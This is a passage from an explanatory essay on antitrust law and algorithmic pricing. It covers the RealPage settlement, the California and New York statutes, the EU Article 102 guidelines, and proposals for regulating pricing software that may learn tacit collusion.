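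Its main argument comes from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who reasoned that if a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell each firm what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either. The comparison works well for private data, because collecting the data is suspicious whoever does it, but it does not cover a program that reads only public prices. The court accepted this limit when it distinguished Rainmaker from petrol stations that all happen to use the same spreadsheet formula.

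The other evidence is weaker than it sounds. A hotel might accept 90% of a program's recommendations because the program forecasts demand well, and most landlords who use RealPage's software reportedly follow it about as often. The plaintiffs also say that room rates rose by 22–25% while occupancy fell by 5–8%, which they call contrary to the hotels' interests. If those are proportional changes, room revenue rose by 12–19%. Whether each hotel acted against its own interest therefore depends on how much the missing guests would have spent in the casino.

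Trial courts have also ruled both ways. Holland & Knight (2026) finds that claims about pooled private data can survive a motion to dismiss, while claims without it tend to fail. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) reports the Third Circuit's warning that even a claim involving pooled data "may well fail" where users routinely depart from the recommended prices.

European law treats shared software similarly. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian booking system whose operator had told travel agencies in a message that it was capping their online discounts. The court held that, even if the agencies had never spoken to one another, judges could presume that those that knew of the message had joined a concerted practice unless they had distanced themselves from it.

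#### What an independent buyer's prices should look like

Harrington argues that the usual plus factor works badly for pricing software. A firm that raises its price loses customers unless its rivals do the same, so a lone price rise looks suspicious. But a firm can profit from better pricing software whether or not its rivals buy it, so buying the software is not a sign of conspiracy.

In Harrington's model, a supplier doesn't profit from softening competition between customers who bought its pricing software independently, even though it knows its program will compete against itself. A firm will pay only for the profit it gains by adopting, and it benefits from other firms' higher prices even if it never buys the program. On average, independent adopters therefore charge the same as non-adopters, however many adopters there are. This is why Harrington proposed looking at whether prices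 rise with the number of adopters.

The result gives courts something to measure, but it depends on a market with so many firms that no single firm affects the average price. A supplier with only two hotels as customers might behave differently.

#### The RealPage settlement

The US government sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, in August 2024 and agreed to settle in November 2025. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage admits nothing and no court decides whether it broke the law.

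The settlement's terms mainly concern data. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists what would apply once a court approved the deal. The software would have to stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents, and any private data used to train RealPage's models would have to be at least 12 months old. The models couldn't estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing users. It must accept a court-appointed monitor and help the government in its case against landlords, according to WRENews' *RealPage Reaches Settlement with DOJ Over Rent Collusion Case*.

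Whether the new limits lower rents depends on why the software raised them, which Calder-Wang and Kim couldn't determine. If RealPage's program was using one landlord's vacancy data to advise another, the limits should help a good deal. If its demand model underestimated how many tenants leave when rents go up, older and less local data could make the error worse.

In a statement filed with the settlement, the Justice Department (2025) says it had also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rental pricing software, on the grounds that its store of landlords' data kept other suppliers out. This charge does not require an agreement among landlords, but it applies only to a supplier that dominates its market.

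#### California and New York

States have begun to legislate, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes. California's 2025 statute, Assembly Bill 325, covers "common pricing algorithms", pricing methods that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data, public or private. It prohibits using or supplying such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing another firm into adopting a price the algorithm recommends. It also lets plaintiffs start a case with less evidence that the firms weren't acting independently. Because the definition includes public data, it could cover a repricer that two Amazon merchants both subscribe to, though a plaintiff would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion.

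New York's 2025 statute covers only rental housing, but it goes further there. A landlord breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses several landlords' data, even if the landlords have never communicated.

### When independent algorithms reach high prices

Neither state's law covers firms that each developed their own program. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, come closer to covering them. Article 102 prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, which several firms can hold jointly without any agreement.

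The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, covers the guidelines' paragraphs on pricing software. Firms are collectively dominant if they can settle on a common policy, monitor whether the others follow it and deter deviation, and if competitors and customers are too weak to disrupt the arrangement. Algorithms from a platform or an outside supplier can help firms find a common price even when their costs and market shares differ, and AI can make rivals' prices easier to monitor. A return to ordinary competition can be enough of a deterrent. According to the guidelines, authorities have rarely used Article 102 in this way, but wider use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance.

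These conditions closely match a reward-punishment scheme. Under grim trigger, for example, the punishment for undercutting is no harsher than a return to the competitive price. Two Q-learners that keep prices high through such a scheme could therefore be collectively dominant if they controlled enough of the market. The conditions would be harder to apply to two programs stuck at a high price because neither has tried undercutting, since no deterrent keeps the price up.

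But a dominant position is lawful until the firms abuse it, and the guidelines deal only with abuses that shut out competitors. They don't cover two sellers that charge 1.78 and leave newcomers alone. Article 102 separately prohibits unfair prices, but an authority applying that rule has to decide what price is fair, which raises Turner's objection again. The guidelines also bind only the Commission, although the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority says they may guide national courts and authorities.

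| Rule | People agree and use software | Competitors share a supplier | Independent algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Yes | If a court can infer an agreement among the competitors | No |
| RealPage settlement | No | RealPage's software only | No |
| California statute | If the software is shared | With a conspiracy or coercion | No |
| New York statute | Landlords with shared software | Landlords only | No |
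| EU Article 101 | Yes | If firms knowingly go along with a common policy | No |
| EU Article 102 guidelines | Only with collective dominance and exclusion of rivals | The same | The same |

How a case is classified can depend on facts that outsiders don't have. Readers usually take the German petrol study as evidence about independent algorithms, but Harrington treats it as a case of shared software, because many German stations bought their software from one developer, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations were all a2i customers, lawyers would ask what data the company pooled, and might never ask whether programs can learn to collude.

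### What lawmakers could change

#### Prohibiting properties of algorithms

Harrington has proposed making some pricing algorithms unlawful because of how they behave, even without an agreement. The argument is that courts look for communication between managers because nobody can inspect a collusive plan in a manager's head, but investigators can run and test a program. A court could also order a firm to remove the offending property from its algorithm, so it would not have to forbid a price.

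This proposal suits the view that learning algorithms really do collude, because it works only if there is a collusive strategy to find. But it is hard to name a property that collusive programs have and competitive ones lack. Responding to a rival's price cut doesn't distinguish them, because the simulated punishments were almost exactly the most profitable responses. A ban on using rivals' past prices would severely impair most repricers and still not cover the programs that Courthoud trained only on their own prices.

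Regulators can more easily target pricing rules that people write than behaviour that programs learn. A repricer's reset option appears on the settings screen, so a regulator could prohibit it without resolving any questions about machine learning. However, the ban would not cover a program that learned the same behaviour.

#### Making the firm answer for the result

Alternatively, the law could hold a firm responsible for what its software charges, whatever anyone intended. The firm chose the program, can switch it off and keeps the extra profit. As long as it faces no penalty for high prices, it has no reason to find out what causes them. A regulator also wouldn't have to decide whether a price results from punishment, poor learning or a difference in speed. This position therefore appeals most to those who think prices can rise without collusion.

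A price ceiling would be the wrong standard. In the standard duopoly, a seller whose rival is stuck at the monopoly price of 1.925 maximizes its profit by charging 1.66. That price is well above the competitive level, but the seller is undercutting its rival as far as is profitable, and a rule against high prices would punish it for the rival's bad software. The regret audit that Hartline and colleagues propose would clear this seller, but it would also catch slow sellers, whom few legislators will want to fine.

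#### Regulating suppliers and platforms

A regulator would have far fewer companies to pursue if it targeted the suppliers of pricing software instead of the thousands of firms that set prices with it. Suppliers also decide what the software optimises and what data it receives. Harrington quotes a warning from Germany's Monopolies Commission that a supplier might regard a tendency towards collusion as a selling point. The best evidence for acting against suppliers comes from a study of rents by Calder-Wang and Kim, which found signs of coordination among users of the same program but not between users of competing programs.

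The simplest rule would forbid competitors from using the same pricing-software supplier. Harrington calls that "extreme and unjustified by the existing evidence", and the same rent data support him, since buildings with the software cut their rents more in the recession than other buildings did. Restrictions on pooling private data are a more proportionate remedy, but they do little about a supplier that uses only public prices and designs its program to raise its customers' joint profit.

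Marketplaces have powers of their own. Amazon decides which offer wins the Buy Box, what price data sellers receive and how often they can reprice. If Brown and MacKay are right that prices rise when some sellers can reprice faster than others, a marketplace could make all price changes take effect at the same set times. That would not prevent learned punishment, because Calvano and colleagues' programs learned it while setting prices simultaneously. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also be reluctant to push prices down.

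#### Waiting for better evidence

Den Boer and colleagues think the threat of learned collusion is unproven. If collusion is as slow and costly to learn as they calculate, few firms will use software that learns it, and new rules would mainly burden useful programs, such as the repricers that lowered prices on Amazon. Harrington, who is much more worried about algorithms, also wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet documented learned collusion in a real market. But the argument that collusion is slow to learn doesn't cover language-model agents.

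Even the sceptics' position would require a change in the law, because den Boer and colleagues make an exception for algorithms that firms design to collude, and current law does not cover all of these. If two firms agree on the design, they have formed an ordinary cartel. But a merchant who switches on a resetting repricer to lead competitors' software to higher prices has made no agreement, so Section 1 and Article 101 do not apply.
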